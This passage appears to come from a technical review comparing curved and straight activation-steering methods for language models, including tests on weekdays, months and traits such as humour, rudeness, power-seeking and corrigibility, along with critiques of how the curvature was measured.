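The learned geometry did far better on weekdays and months but worse on letters and ages. More surprisingly, the labelled curve no longer did better overall than a straight line.

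Steering seems to have failed with both these methods. A weekday was the model's most likely next word at only 4% of the points on the straight paths and 5% of those on the labelled curve, compared with 100% for the learned geometry. Wurgaft and colleagues, using the same layer and the same number of dimensions, had seen the probability pass steadily from one day to the next. The two studies used different versions of Llama, but it is not clear that this explains the difference. If a path hardly moves the model towards its target, the shape of the path can't matter much. Such a path can even score well, because outputs that barely change stay natural. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that this is why their own method lost on letters and ages.

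They also point out that their learned paths replaced all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while the straight path and the labelled curve replaced only the part within 64 dimensions. When they confined their method to the same 64 dimensions, none of the 22 versions they tried did noticeably better than a straight line. So the gain may have come from replacing the whole hidden state. Testing a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions would settle this, and they list it as a next step.

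In the weekday experiment, they checked the learned distances against exact ones computed from the language model's last layers. The two methods produced almost the same paths, and their points differed by 0.2% of the distance from start to finish. This suggests that the small network learned what it was meant to. But the paths would also agree if both stayed close to a straight line, so this check can't replace the missing comparison.

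The exact method took about three minutes per path on a graphics processor, and the learned one took about 30 seconds. A straight path takes almost no time to compute.

### Steering traits that have no order

*Curveball Steering* deals with traits such as humour or a desire for power, which, unlike the days of the week, have no obvious order. Like ordinary steering, the method starts from two sets of examples, one with the trait and one without. It adds squares and products of the hidden state's numbers (and sometimes cubes), finds the 20 main components of the enlarged data, and shifts the hidden state in the space of those components, along the line between the two groups' averages. It then finds the ordinary hidden state that best matches the result and adds back whatever the 20 components left out.

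If the original numbers are x and y, for example, the enlarged space also includes x², xy and y². A fixed step in that space can correspond to different steps in x and y, depending on the starting point.

For the first four traits, the table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing a matching answer to a multiple-choice question. For the rest, it shows the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to free-form answers. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

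| Trait | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aware | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigible | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humorous | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rude | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excited | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sad | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On free-form answers, it won three, lost four and tied one. In Llama, it was much worse at producing rudeness and humour.

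*Curveball Steering* attributes the gains to curvature, which it measures by dividing the geodesic distance between two hidden states by the straight-line distance. It finds ratios well above 1, but it measures the two distances in different spaces. It compresses the hidden states into short codes with variational autoencoders, then measures the geodesic in the units of the hidden states and the straight line in the units of the codes. A decoder that multiplied every code by three would therefore give a ratio of 3 even if the space were flat. Measuring both distances in the original space would avoid this problem.

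The gains may also come from the length of the steps. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, while the curved method's step length varies with the starting point. In the analysis of Llama, step length correlated with distance to the target at 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three traits with the largest gains. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, where the curved method did worse than ordinary steering. Scaling a straight vector for each starting point might therefore achieve much of the same improvement. Such scaling worked for cells that respond to interferon in the same direction but by different amounts.

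The tests on artificial spheres, where straight steering failed as the curvature rose, have a similar problem. A more strongly curved sphere is also smaller. At the highest curvature, the sphere was only 1 unit across before the researchers projected it into 512 dimensions, while the steering strength went up to 20. A straight step of that length ends far outside the data. The curved method can't overshoot in the same way, because in this test it built each result from a weighted average of existing data points. It would be fairer to compare it with a method that takes a straight step but stops at the edge of the data.

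The extra flexibility also requires more computation, because the method compares the hidden state with every stored example for each new token. With 2,000 examples, that takes at least 2,000 times as much arithmetic as adding one vector.

### When straight steps are enough

The results of Wurgaft and colleagues are the best evidence that a curved path can help, but they don't show that the path needs to be smooth. Much of the benefit may come from passing through the right places in the right order. On a circle, a straight line between two points an angle φ apart strays from the curve by at most

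R × (1 − cos(φ/2))

| Straight line between | Angle | Greatest distance from the circle, as a share of its radius |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring months | 30° | 3% |
| Neighbouring weekdays | 51° | 10% |
| Months four apart | 120° | 50% |
| Months six apart | 180° | 100% |

A chain of straight lines from each month to the next therefore stays almost on the circle, and each link is ordinary addition with a local offset. Gupta and colleagues found that the model may never produce hidden states between neighbouring days. If so, the exact shape of the path there matters even less. The chain still needs the order of the months, but it doesn't need a spline, a learned measure of distance or products of coordinates.

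Reusing an offset elsewhere in the space is more error-prone than following a chain. The error grows quickly with distance, so the easiest repair is often to choose an example pair close to the item in question.

Other failures need different repairs. If irrelevant information distorts the offsets, a fixed filter can help, as it did for countries and capitals in Llama 2. If the database already records the property that should change, such as how wet a valley is, a search restricted by that property can find a wetter valley without an offset.

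The arithmetic may need no repair for a yes/no attribute. A spline needs at least three points to bend, so one drawn through only the average masculine word and the average feminine word is the straight line between them.
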